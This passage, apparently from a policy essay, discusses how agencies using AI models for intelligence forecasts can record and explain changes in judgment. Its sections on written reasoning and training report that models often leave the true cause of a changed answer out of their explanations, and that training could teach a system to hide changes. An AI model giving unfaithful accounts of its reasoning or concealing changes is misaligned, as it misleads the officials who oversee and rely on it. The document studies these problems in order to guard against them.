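The results were less clear over many cases. In the first group of three models, the model switched to the rival after the relevant sentence but not after the unrelated one in about 25 of 380 cases, and did the reverse in seven. This difference is real but involves a small share of the cases. A second group of three models showed no clear difference (ten cases against six).

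Rastogi's strongest result came from adding a sentence unrelated to the model's reason. When the model had six options, adding this sentence to the rival it had named changed its choice more often than adding it to another option, by 36 cases to nine. The rival was probably the model's second choice, so any change to it could be enough to make the model switch. If Rastogi had added only the relevant sentence, some switches of this kind would have been counted as proof that the reason mattered.

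A simpler check, looking in the profile for the fact the model called missing, caught more. The fact was there in about 32% of the specific rejections. A reviewer could catch that kind of false reason by reading the source, without rerunning anything.

Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. In a new session the model makes a new decision, which can show that a fact affects its choices in general but not that the fact caused the original choice. The inserted sentences also read less naturally than the text around them, and when Rastogi compared only the cases where the two sentences were most alike in fluency, the main effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

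### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write a long working text before they answer, and an agency might hope to find the true cause of a changed judgment there. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours one option. The hint had an effect if the model gives a different answer without it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), such hints changed the answers of twelve reasoning models in 20.2% to 44.6% of cases, depending on the model.

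*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, all from open-weight models.

| Where the hint was mentioned | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models did not mention the hint in two-thirds of their final answers, and in about one case in eight they did not mention it in their reasoning either. They probably admitted relying on the hint less often than these figures suggest, because the study searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

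Asking a model why its judgment changed doesn't reliably reveal the reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers. When asked about the change, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text. The study left out commercial models whose reasoning is not public. An agency that buys such a model may have the same difficulty, because it can't check reasoning that the provider doesn't show.

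When a judgment changes, the model's explanation may omit the influence of the front office's view, the old judgment or the order of the reports. An explanation that cites the mines but not the front office would look fine to a reviewer who saw only the product. Saving the full prompt and reasoning with each judgment would at least give the reviewer a chance to notice the omission.

### Removing the cited report

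An agency can test the system's explanation of a changed judgment by removing the report it cites, running the system again many times, and seeing whether the judgment goes back to what it was. Rastogi notes that ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, already tested explanations by rerunning models with parts of the text erased.

Suppose the system's average estimate for closure was 0.40 with the old folder and is 0.62 with the new one. The explanation says that a report of mines on the coast caused the change. Removing that one report could give several results. The agency should also remove an unrelated report of similar length, because Rastogi's work shows that any edit can disturb a choice, and it should try adding the mines report to the old folder by itself. These are invented averages for three possible situations:

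| Folder | Mines report caused the change | Mines report made no difference | Another report repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old folder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| New folder | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| New folder without the mines report | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| New folder without an unrelated report | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Old folder plus the mines report | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The explanation passes in the first situation because removing the mines report returns the estimate almost to its old value, while removing the unrelated report barely changes it. The number of runs needed for each row depends on how much the estimates vary between runs, as it does when detecting any revision.

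A pass shows that the system's usual judgment depends on that report, given everything else in the folder. It does not show that the report is true or that the estimate moved by the right amount. The report may have mattered for the wrong reason. One of the systems that Lu and Zhang tested raised its forecasts when it received more articles of any kind. To check for this, the agency can replace the report with a version in which the navy is removing mines from the coast. If the estimate stays at 0.62, the system was reacting to the report's topic, not its content.

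A pass also describes the average of many runs, while the published judgment may have come from just one. If most runs return "likely" with the report and "unlikely" without it, the explanation is a fair account of why the system's judgment changed, but the report does not explain the published judgment if that came from an unusual run.

A failure is harder to interpret. If the agency only removes the report, the second and third columns of the table look identical, because a second report of the same mines keeps the estimate high. The agency can tell the two columns apart by adding the mines report to the old folder. When an explanation cites two sources, removing one at a time could suggest that neither mattered, so the agency should remove them together, along with any summary that repeats them.

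Sometimes the estimate goes only part of the way back, say to 0.52. The mines report then accounts for about half the change, and an honest explanation would have to include the other causes. If many small pieces of evidence changed the judgment, removing any one of them will have little effect, and the agency would have to remove whole groups of reports.

The test can also fail because of how the agency runs it. If the prompt still contains the new judgment, or an old answer that quotes the removed report, the model may stick to the new judgment even though the report itself is gone. Where software trims a long folder to fit the context window, removing one report may let another back in, so the agency has to check that the rest of the input stayed the same.

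A human analyst can't forget the mines to find out what she would have thought without them. The closest human case is the 2007 estimate on Iran, where a nearly finished draft from before the new intelligence happened to repeat the 2005 judgment. With a model, an agency can compare judgments made with and without the new evidence whenever it wants.

The method works less well when the explanation cites different reasoning, because there is no report to remove. If the explanation is that the system no longer assumes the government needs oil revenue, the agency can tell it to make that assumption again and see whether the estimate falls. If the estimate doesn't change, the explanation is doubtful, but a fall is only weak evidence for it, because the instruction would probably lower the estimate whether or not dropping the assumption had raised it.

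## Records that tie each revision to its evidence

Removing a report and rerunning the model can test an explanation, but it takes many runs and works badly when reports overlap. An agency can avoid part of this work if the system calculates its judgment from an evidence record. This is a stored list of the items behind the judgment and the weight each one had at a given time. The explanation of a change then comes from the same numbers as the judgment. The CIA tried this with human analysts more than fifty years ago.

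### The CIA's experiments with Bayes' theorem

Starting in 1967, CIA staff studied ways of getting probabilities from analysts. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (Zlotnick, 1972), written by a participant, describes one of them. An analyst gave starting odds of war once, then judged only how much more likely each new item, such as a troop deployment near a border, would be if war were imminent than if it weren't. If he judged an item twice as likely, a computer doubled the odds and used the result as the starting point for the next item. Zlotnick thought this would free analysts from having to defend opinions already on record.

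A live test came in 1969, after several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices began with estimates between 20% and 85%. Each week in September, they gave a new overall estimate in the usual way and listed the events that had influenced them. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated the probability that each event had really happened, and how probable the event would be with and without a coming war. A version of Bayes' rule turned these answers into a second estimate.

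The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate had stayed below the direct one all month, so it looked better in hindsight. This is weak evidence for the method's accuracy, because any procedure that lowered the estimates would have looked good in a month without a war.

The record itself was more useful. Before the experiment, analysts had accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because "there was no record of who had considered what". Afterwards, anyone could see that Analyst B had treated Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while Analyst E had taken it as strong evidence against war. Fisk called this a kind of accounting system for intelligence analysis.

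In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research used Bayesian analysis for regular reports on possible wars, including one between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer (1976) describes the routine in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. Analysts submitted items of evidence in one or two sentences, each with its date and source. A coordinator circulated the combined list without the contributors' names, and each analyst independently rated every relevant item.

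One sample item was an Israeli minister's remark that the economy was in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst might judge the remark 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack on Syria and 80% likely if it wasn't. The ratio of those two probabilities is about 1.24, so the remark would raise a 10% estimate of an attack to only 12%. The reports printed the items with the resulting graphs, so readers could weigh the evidence for themselves.

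None of the feared attacks happened during the periods covered, so the reports never showed whether the method would warn of a real one. The reports were also at least three days old when they reached readers, and Schweitzer considered the procedure too cumbersome for crises.

The method also depended on a few supporters. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, writes that the Bayesian reports were the first major project of the CIA's new methods staff and that director William Colby had suggested them. Colby's approval "opened many doors". Country analysts typically ranged from sceptical to hostile at first, but most later said the work had been worth doing. Heuer expected the narrative essay to remain dominant for questions such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after Tito's death.

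The Defense Intelligence Agency's use of percentages in the same years had similar problems. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, attributes its end mainly to the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. A 1977 study based on 97 interviews found that numerical scales had not appealed much to users, and some analysts feared that the figures implied too much precision. These problems probably hurt the Bayesian reports too. Marchio (2026), in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, concludes that the decade's wider effort to change how agencies produced analysis was disappointing.

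A language model removes one obstacle, the labour of rating every item. The others remain.

### Reading the change from the record

For several items of evidence, the odds formula is:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Odds are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't, and each LR is the likelihood ratio of one item of evidence. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

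Suppose the record on the strait starts from a prior of 40%, or odds of 0.667. A human source's report that the navy has moved mines to the coast has a ratio of 2.5. An intercepted message showing the oil ministry booking tankers for the autumn has a ratio of 0.8, which counts slightly against closure. In June the agency decides that the human source is unreliable and withdraws the report.

| Items in the record | Odds | Probability | Term |
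|---|---|---|---|
| Mines report and tanker message | 0.667 × 2.5 × 0.8 = 1.333 | 57% | likely |
| Tanker message only | 0.667 × 0.8 = 0.533 | 35% | unlikely |

An analyst can read the explanation from the table: "In May we judged closure likely. We now judge it unlikely, because we have withdrawn the source who reported mines on the coast." This explanation names the actual cause, because the withdrawn report was the only thing that changed in the calculation. The analyst doesn't have to ask a model for its reasons, which often leave out the real one, as the tests with hints showed.

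The same stored numbers give 57% every time, so the judgment does not vary from run to run. But unlike a stored answer, it updates as soon as an item is added to the record or removed from it.

A reader can also work out how fragile the judgment was. The estimate stays at or above 55% only if the mines report has a ratio of at least 2.3. An official who thinks the ratio should have been 2 would have called closure "roughly even" in May, and can now dispute that specific number.

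All this depends on publishing the calculated figure. If someone feels that 57% is too high and writes "roughly even chance" instead, the record no longer explains the published judgment.

### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) present a modern version, called AuditForecast, in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. It consists of instructions and a fixed output format for a language model that can search the web and run code. They designed it because forecasting agents tend to list evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability without showing how the evidence led to it.

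In the first stage, the model estimates a base probability, which assumes that things continue on their present course. If a standard quantitative method suits the question, the model must choose it first and then search only for the numbers the method needs. Otherwise, the model makes a qualitative estimate and states its assumptions.

In the second stage, the model looks for factors that could change the estimate and runs two checks on each. In the scope check, it determines whether the base probability already reflects the factor. In the independence check, it determines whether two factors have the same underlying cause and, if so, merges them or drops one. In the third stage, the model gives each remaining factor a multiplier, and code applies the odds formula.

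One of the published examples asks whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May. The price was $296.71 and the shares typically moved about 1.5% a day, which gave a base probability of 23.6%. Three multipliers then adjusted this probability: 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 because the shares had risen above $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once, and 1.12 for strong company results. The final forecast was 19%, and the shares did not close above $300. Three research agents that wrote ordinary prose reports had put the chance at 43%, 45% and 75%.

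On hundreds of questions that resolved in April and May 2026, AuditForecast did better than an ordinary search agent running on the same model. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions from two prediction markets. The market column shows the forecast implied by prices when the agent ran.

| Model and market | Search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
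| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

AuditForecast beat the search agent in all six rows and the market in four. It also beat the search agent with all three models on FutureX, a separate benchmark, though the difference was tiny with GPT-5.4-mini.

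Structured output alone was not enough to produce these gains. Cao and colleagues also tried a looser format in which the model listed evidence, weighted each item and combined the weights by any method. The model nearly always started at 50% and added or subtracted points, with no reason for starting there. This format scored worse than AuditForecast on both markets.

The independence check also seems to matter. On questions where it led the model to merge factors, the model kept 1.12 factors on average, compared with 2.62 when the researchers switched the check off. Without the check, the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. Even with the check on, two stronger models found double counting in 5.8% and 8.7% of cases. These tests used only 37 questions, and the model merged factors on fewer than half of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

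### A new record on every run

AuditForecast's forecasts still vary between runs. Cao and colleagues ran it five times on each of 50 questions, and the standard deviation for each question averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. The earlier examples use this spread. The test did not include the search agent, so it can't show whether the structure made the forecasts steadier.

The formula adds no randomness, so the variation must come from what the model puts into it. When the same factor appeared in several runs, GPT-5.4 gave it multipliers whose logarithms had a standard deviation of only 0.074. A change of that size moves a forecast near 50% by about two percentage points. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from the base probability and from which factors the model includes. For stock questions, the model chose the same type of formula in 91.8% of forecasts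 but took its figure for price swings from different sources.

An agency that ran AuditForecast from scratch on Monday and again on Tuesday would therefore get two separate records. It could compare them to see where the runs diverged, which is more than it could learn from two essays, but Tuesday's record would not be a revision of Monday's. To get the benefit shown in the worked example, the agency would have to keep Monday's record and update it on Tuesday.

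### Agents that carry their beliefs forward

Some forecasting agents already keep a running record while they research. Chai and colleagues built one, DeepForecaster, alongside their study of agents' errors. When it finishes a line of inquiry, it uses a tool called "fold" to record its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence so far, a summary of its searches and a list of what to look into next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and this record, called a belief state.

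On 126 Polymarket questions, adding the fold tool to an untrained model improved its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193. Training then lowered it to 0.147, which is better than GPT-5.5's 0.205 but worse than the human reference score of 0.134.

DeepForecaster's record would only partly satisfy the change standard. Each fold adds to the evidence and search history but overwrites the probabilities and the reasons for them. An analyst needs those to compare an old judgment with a new one, so an agency would have to save a copy at every fold. Because the evidence list has no fixed weights, a reader also can't recalculate the forecast after deleting an item.

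The summary can also be wrong, and the agent can't check it against the raw results because they are gone. Chai and colleagues tried to prevent such errors during training by giving the lowest possible reward to any stretch of work that invented facts or distorted the belief state.

A system that Murphy published in 2026 updates its beliefs more often. Yuan and colleagues describe it as sequential Bayesian updating of a structured belief state written in words, whereas the usual practice is to add each new article to the prompt. It appears to be the system that Chai and colleagues call the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which records a probability and a summary of the evidence at every search or other tool call. Another system, Milkyway, returns to unresolved questions and updates its stored forecast as news arrives, which is closest to what an analyst does between publications.

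### When one belief depends on another

The worked example had just two items, each bearing directly on the final question, but real assessments have layers of judgments. The mines report might support the belief that the navy is preparing for action, which supports separate judgments about the strait and a port. If the agency withdraws the report, someone has to find everything that depended on it.

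A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, addresses this problem by storing a justification for each belief. When a justification fails, the system follows the links and withdraws any belief that no longer has support. If a satellite image independently shows the mines, the system keeps the belief about them even after losing the human source. *PACMI* (2026) summarises these older ideas and applies them to the memory of AI agents.

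A 1986 version by Johan de Kleer labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. The belief about mines might have two labels, "the source is honest" and "the crates in the image contain mines". An analyst who doubts the crates and a colleague who doubts the source can then use the same record to see what follows from each view.

The formal theory of belief revision, called AGM after its creators' initials, distinguishes contraction from revision, which matters when a source fails. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. Revision, in AGM, means taking on a new belief and dropping whatever conflicts with it. Losing the human source calls for contraction, because the agency no longer has grounds to say that the mines are on the coast but hasn't learned that they are elsewhere.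 In the odds formula, the ratio of 2.5 becomes 1. A satellite image of an empty coast would be new evidence, with its own ratio below 1.

Recent work on AI memory applies these methods to notes that a model writes for itself. It tries to prevent a failure that can occur even when the sources are good. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) points out that every record can be accurate until something else changes. For example, a note that "closure would follow a breakdown in talks" may stay in memory long after the government that held that policy has left office.

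Finding the links is the hard part. In PACMI's benchmark, people annotated the links, and extracting them from ordinary text remains future work. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* uses a model to extract the justifications from dialogue, but the model is given only part of the memory. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong links cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

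*MemShift* (2026) found that a log of the documents a model had open only approximates what a stored conclusion depends on. For example, a model may read forty cables but use only two. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, suggests marking each link between a conclusion and a document as verified support, a loose association or unknown, so that the system can recheck the doubtful links without presenting the record as a complete derivation.

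*TRACE* (2026) splits the search for links into two steps. A model first proposes many pairs in which a later observation might undermine an earlier statement. A second step checks whether the earlier statement could still hold, given the later evidence. For example, a new conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so the method may miss some links.

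*PACMI* argues that a system should keep withdrawn records, because an old record is still the right answer to a question about the past. An analyst explaining why a judgment changed from "likely" in May to "unlikely" in June needs the May judgment and the discredited report behind it. *MemShift* notes that recalculating a result after an input changes is deterministic in ordinary software but usually not with a language model. If the system rewrites a summary because a source was withdrawn, the new summary may differ for reasons unrelated to the source, which brings run-to-run variation back into the record.

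### The weights still come from the model

The formula guarantees that the judgment follows from the weights, but not that the weights are good. Cao and colleagues had another model research what happened after each stock forecast and assess the factors with hindsight. It rated 73% of the multipliers correct in direction and 66% reasonable in size, and those with the wrong size were overstated much more often than understated. Igoe and colleagues also found that current models updated too much, whereas Yuan and colleagues concluded that the small models they tested updated too little. The size ratings deserve some scepticism, because a single outcome can't show whether a multiplier should have been 1.2 or 1.5.

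The forecasts also missed about a quarter of the important factors that the model could have found at the time. For stock questions resolving on 22 April, news of a ceasefire involving Iran drove much of the market's rise. The model often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summary but listed it as a factor in only about half of the forecasts. A reader who looked only at the listed factors would not see that omission.

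A model could also decide on an answer first and then choose multipliers that produce it. Schweitzer reports that some CIA analysts did something similar, adjusting their ratings when they disliked where the calculation was heading, though this was rare. The office almost eliminated the practice by taking names off the calculated results and giving analysts a separate chart for their personal opinions.

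Zlotnick noticed that this can also happen less deliberately. An analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never put missiles in Cuba will tend to disbelieve refugees who say they have seen some. The old opinion then counts twice, once in the prior odds and again in the low weight for the new report. An agency could reduce this risk by having the model rate each item several times, in separate runs without the current estimate, and storing the average.

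Storing a source's reliability separately from the meaning of its report would also help. Schweitzer's analysts combined the two in a single rating to save effort. A ratio of 1.2 could then mean that a trustworthy source had reported something minor, or that a dubious one had reported something alarming. If the agency later came to trust the dubious source, nobody could tell from the record how far the estimate should rise.

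### Sources that are not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the items of evidence are independent of each other, both assuming the event will happen and assuming it won't. Intelligence reports often fail this condition. Two agencies may be quoting the same informant, and classification rules may prevent a system from finding out. The CIA's coordinators and AuditForecast both merge obvious duplicates, but this leaves the hidden ones in place.

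Items from separate sources can also depend on each other. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By the time the troops move, the analyst already thinks the large country is either planning to invade or bluffing. A country that was bluffing would move troops too, so the movement hardly changes the odds of an invasion.

The strait case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the chance of seeing the navy load mines is 80% if closure is coming, 70% if the government is bluffing and 5% if it is doing neither. At first the analyst thinks that if closure isn't coming, there is a 20% chance of a bluff. The chance of mine-loading without closure is then 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%, and the ratio is 0.80/0.18, about 4.4. After weeks of threats, the analyst raises that 20% to 90%, and the ratio falls to 0.80/0.635,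 about 1.3.

If the threats turn out to be a mistranslation, deleting their ratio from the record is not enough, because the mines report should also go back to about 4.4. The subtraction in the worked example is correct only when no other weight depended on the withdrawn item. A record that stored these dependencies, as a truth maintenance system does, could at least flag the mines report for a new rating.

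Some evidence doesn't fit the ratio well. In 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, in order to stop the missiles from coming. A mechanical analyst might still raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that such warnings are more likely if missiles are on the way. Zlotnick suggests that for such evidence the analyst should imagine even odds, judge directly how the evidence would change them, and use the result as the ratio. That works, but it brings back the overall opinion that the method was meant to avoid.

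### Markets, sports and slower questions

AuditForecast's questions were mostly about share prices, cryptocurrencies, entertainment and sports, and all of them resolved within a week. Many had a natural base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.0938. Most of the accuracy came from a formula for price movements, and no comparable formula exists for a government's decision to close a strait. For a question like that, the base probability would be another judgment by the model, and most of the accuracy would have to come from the factors.

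Intelligence questions also stay open for months, and evidence weakens as it ages. By June, a government's promise from January is weaker evidence of its policy. Schweitzer's office, which asked about the next 30 days in every report, dropped older items and recalculated from the analysts' starting estimates using only evidence from a fixed period. For a question with a deadline, such as closure by the end of the year, Schweitzer suggested adding the passage of time as a separate item. The record could then show that an estimate had fallen because four quiet months had passed.

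### When the reasoning changes

The format suits new information best, since a new report becomes a new line. A change of reasoning may instead alter the prior or several weights at once. The record will show that the tanker message's weight went from 0.8 to 1, but the reader also needs to know what was wrong with 0.8.

De Kleer's labels offer a partial solution. The agency could note beside the 0.8 that it assumes the government needs oil revenue. If the analyst later drops this assumption because a foreign ally has promised to cover the losses, the message no longer counts against closure. With the mines report still counted, the estimate rises from 57% to about 63%, and the analyst can see in the record which assumption caused the change. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the reason behind each claim along with its source and version, and records kept this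 way could include such notes.

Separate entries for new evidence and for changes in the weight given to existing evidence would have shown readers with clearance how much each contributed to the CIA's 2025 judgment on the origin of COVID-19.

Some changes of reasoning don't fit even then. An analyst may realise that "closure" covers both a total blockade and a few days of harassment, and that the evidence points to harassment. She would have to split the hypothesis in two and rate every item again. The old and new ratios would apply to different hypotheses, so comparing them could not explain the change. She would have to explain in words why the new division is better.

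## Writing the standard into the rules for an AI analyst

An evidence record helps readers only if a rule requires the agency to keep it and somebody checks the published explanation against it. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already requires U.S. agencies to design AI so that staff can follow the analytic standards, including those in Directive 203. It does not specify what a system must store or print when a judgment changes. An agency could fill that gap by working through the change standard clause by clause.

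### Requirements that can be checked

| What the clause asks for | What the system stores | What it prints | A test that would catch a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a major judgment is new, unchanged or changed | Every published judgment on the topic, with its exact wording, date and estimate | The last published judgment, quoted exactly, or "initial coverage" | Compare the quotation with the archive, and ask about a topic with no earlier judgment to see whether the system invents one |
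| How new information or different reasoning led to the judgment | The folder, prompt, model version, settings and output of every run | The cause of the change: evidence, reasoning, model version or wording | Remove the cited report and rerun, then run the old folder on the new model |
| No boilerplate | A log of each comparison between old and new | Nothing about consistency unless the log shows a comparison | Ask reviewers to match explanations to changes |
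| A note of any change in a recurrent product | The judgments in earlier editions | A note when a judgment changes | Alter one term in a draft and see whether the system flags it |
| Attention to significant differences, such as between agencies | Other agencies' current judgments | Both judgments, and whether chance could explain the gap | Plant a conflicting judgment and see whether the product mentions it |

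Ordinary software should copy the earlier judgment from the archive, because a language model might misquote it. The system should retrieve it only after producing a new judgment, since models tend to stick to an answer they can see.

ODNI recognises only two causes of change, new information and different reasoning. The system needs the other two labels so that nobody has to report the effect of a new model or a reworded question as one of those two. If only the wording caused the change, the analyst should decide which version of the question is the right one and use it on both the old and the new folder. If the shift is no larger than chance would produce, the published judgment should stand.

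The change standard doesn't mention repeated runs, so the duty to disclose them fits better under the first tradecraft standard, which says products should describe the quality of their methodologies. From the number of runs and the spread of their answers, a reader can see how easily the same method could have produced a different judgment.

Busy officials may not want such figures. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, Hughes, Carter and colleagues gave 16 senior officials fictional AI findings about election security in an exercise. The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and one felt too ignorant of AI to make a decision. The study recommends plain wording in the product itself, with technical detail available on request, perhaps in an annex. The main text would then need only one sentence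 about the runs.

For the boilerplate test, an agency could take 20 changed judgments on similar subjects, strip the names and dates from the explanations, and ask a reviewer to pair each explanation with its change. A reviewer who guesses will get one right on average. If reviewers did little better than that, the explanations would fit almost any change. A high score shows only that the explanations are specific, so the agency still has to test whether they are true.

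### The same change explained badly and well

Take the earlier example in which the average estimate for closure rose from 40% to 58% after an agency received new reports and also changed its model. A bad explanation might read:

> We now judge that closure of the strait this year is likely. We based this on a comprehensive review of available reporting, including recent naval activity, and on refined reasoning.

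Every phrase could be defended, but the reader doesn't learn what the old judgment was or that the model changed. The mention of naval activity suggests that new reports caused the whole shift, although they account for only about a third of it. "Refined" implies that somebody compared two arguments. A better version would be:

> We now judge closure this year "likely", up from "unlikely" on 12 May. About a third of the increase comes from two July reports that the navy is loading mines. The rest followed our June change to a new AI model, which gives more weight to the navy's spring exercises. Two analysts who reviewed the exercises agree that our May assessment gave them too little weight. Each estimate is the average of ten runs.

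The annex would give the spread of the runs and the averages for all four combinations of old and new folder and model.

The analysts' review makes the change of model an acceptable reason under the directive. Without the review, the agency could have justified a rise only to 45%, the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance".

### Whether "different reasoning" covers a change of model

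There is a fair argument that a change of model counts as different reasoning. When a new analyst takes over a subject and interprets the old evidence differently, the agency calls this different reasoning and doesn't announce the change of staff. A new model may also interpret the evidence better.

But the new analyst has to say what her predecessor missed, and colleagues can dispute her account. ODNI asks products to make clear *how* the reasoning led to the judgment, and "we installed a new model" does not do that. A new model can bring different reasoning, but somebody has to find and assess it. One practical check is whether the explanation gives a sceptical colleague a claim about the strait to dispute, even if she doesn't know that the model changed.

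Another approach would treat the model as a source. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests this for systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. Analysts would judge the system's reliability by its past performance, as they do with human sources. A new model's answer might then count as new information.

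I don't think this works for the change standard. — 

A human source has seen or heard something the agency didn't know, whereas the new model works from the same folder as the old one. Counting its answer as new information would therefore count the same evidence twice. A new model also has no track record on slow questions like this one. SCSP expects agencies to need several model updates a year, so they may replace a model before the outcomes of its forecasts are known.

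### When an update changes many judgments at once

Suppose an agency maintains 300 judgments, with estimates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a new model raises each estimate by four points. An estimate gets a new likelihood term if it was less than four points below one of the six borders between likelihood bands. About 24% of the estimates are that close, so the wording of about 72 judgments would change without any new intelligence.

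Explaining the changed judgments one at a time would serve readers badly. If all 72 products carried the note "our model has changed", it would be true but tell readers nothing about the subject. If a model wrote 72 separate explanations, each could cite real reports that had little to do with the change. An official who saw a dozen warnings rise in one week might also conclude that the world had become more dangerous.

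The agency could instead run both models on the same saved folders before switching. It would then send readers one notice listing every affected judgment and the typical size and direction of the shift. The published judgments would stay in force until analysts reviewed them, starting with the most important.

Directive 505 provides some of the mechanisms this standard needs. ODNI requires a registry of models, tests for unexpected shifts in performance, and at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade an assigned function. Those 30 days would be a good time to run the old and new models side by side. But the notice goes to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, not to the people who read the products. A general rise in estimates also may not count as a shift in performance, since nobody yet knows which estimates are right.

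The directive also exempts free public AI tools from most of its rules if agencies use them unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot an unclassified question could therefore get a different answer from an updated model that no agency had registered.

Keeping the old model indefinitely would avoid mass changes, but its performance would probably decline. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data came to differ from their training data. SCSP recommends archiving the training data and settings of systems that make high-impact assessments, so that agencies can test whether the systems' decisions are repeatable. A buyer of a commercial model will rarely get its training data, but could ask the provider to keep the old version available for a fixed period.

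### Answers that nobody published

Suppose two officials ask a system about the strait on the same afternoon, and it tells one that closure is "unlikely" and the other that it is "likely". Neither answer departs from previously published analysis if the agency has published none. Directive 203 doesn't define "analytic product", so it is unclear whether its standards apply to these answers.

Agencies are moving in this direction. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open sources and lets analysts question it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. Technologists at SCSP's workshops also expected officials to use more "self-service". *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes teams of people and AI that keep refining their insights as new intelligence arrives. The Cipher Brief's *After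 the Intelligence Cycle* argues that agencies should rethink the whole sequence from collection to dissemination instead of using AI to speed it up. If analysis is continuous, there may be no obvious earlier edition to compare a new judgment with.

The change standard's last clause covers significant differences in judgment "such as" those between two agencies, which leaves room for differences between two answers from one system. The purpose of intelligence is also a good reason to apply the standard to those answers. In *ai and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making to an intelligence service. An official who acts on a chatbot's answer has delegated just as much as one who acts on a printed report.

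The simplest reform would treat delivery to an official as publication. The system would record each major judgment it gave and check later answers against that record, no matter who asked. If the agency had already published a judgment, the official would first see that judgment and its date, then whether current evidence still supported it. If the judgment later changed, the system would notify everyone who had received the old one. Practitioners at the SCSP workshops wanted analysts to get a similar alert when a new assessment departs from an earlier one and customers need to know.

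Each answer should also combine several runs. In the earlier example with an average estimate of 53%, averaging ten runs per answer would cut the chance that two officials see different terms from 46% to about 11%.

This reform would have drawbacks. The system would have to recognise when two officials had asked the same question, and a wrong match would produce false notices of change. Officials may not want colleagues to know what they asked, so notices should not name them. Differences in clearance are harder to handle, because an official who isn't cleared for the mines report may properly get a different answer, and telling that official why could reveal that the report exists.

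### The instruction to be consistent

A developer might try to meet the standard by telling the system to stay consistent with published judgments. That instruction could easily strengthen models' tendency to stick to an old answer. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system trained on past military intelligence might repeat old assessments instead of examining present circumstances.

Training could also teach a system to hide changes. If reviewers mark it down for every change they find poorly explained, it can score better by changing its judgments less often. It could also keep the word "unlikely" while narrowing what counts as closure without saying so. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the training would reward whatever reviewers failed to notice.

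*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center by a serving intelligence analyst, calls for a tool that is "consistent but updated". In McMahon's example, a system that has interpreted a suspect's erratic driving as an attempt to evade surveillance should revise its findings when a new report shows that someone else was driving.

Tests should therefore reward both stability and change. An agency could give a system four kinds of case:

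- the same folder twice, when the judgment should stay put
- a folder with a decisive new report, when it should move
- a folder from which a key report has been withdrawn, when it should move back
- a folder that plainly contradicts the published judgment, when the system should depart from that judgment and say so

The agency should report the four results separately, because an average could hide a failure on one of them.

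To catch slow drift in a daily product, the system should compare each edition with the last judgment the agency published and explained, as well as with the previous day's edition.

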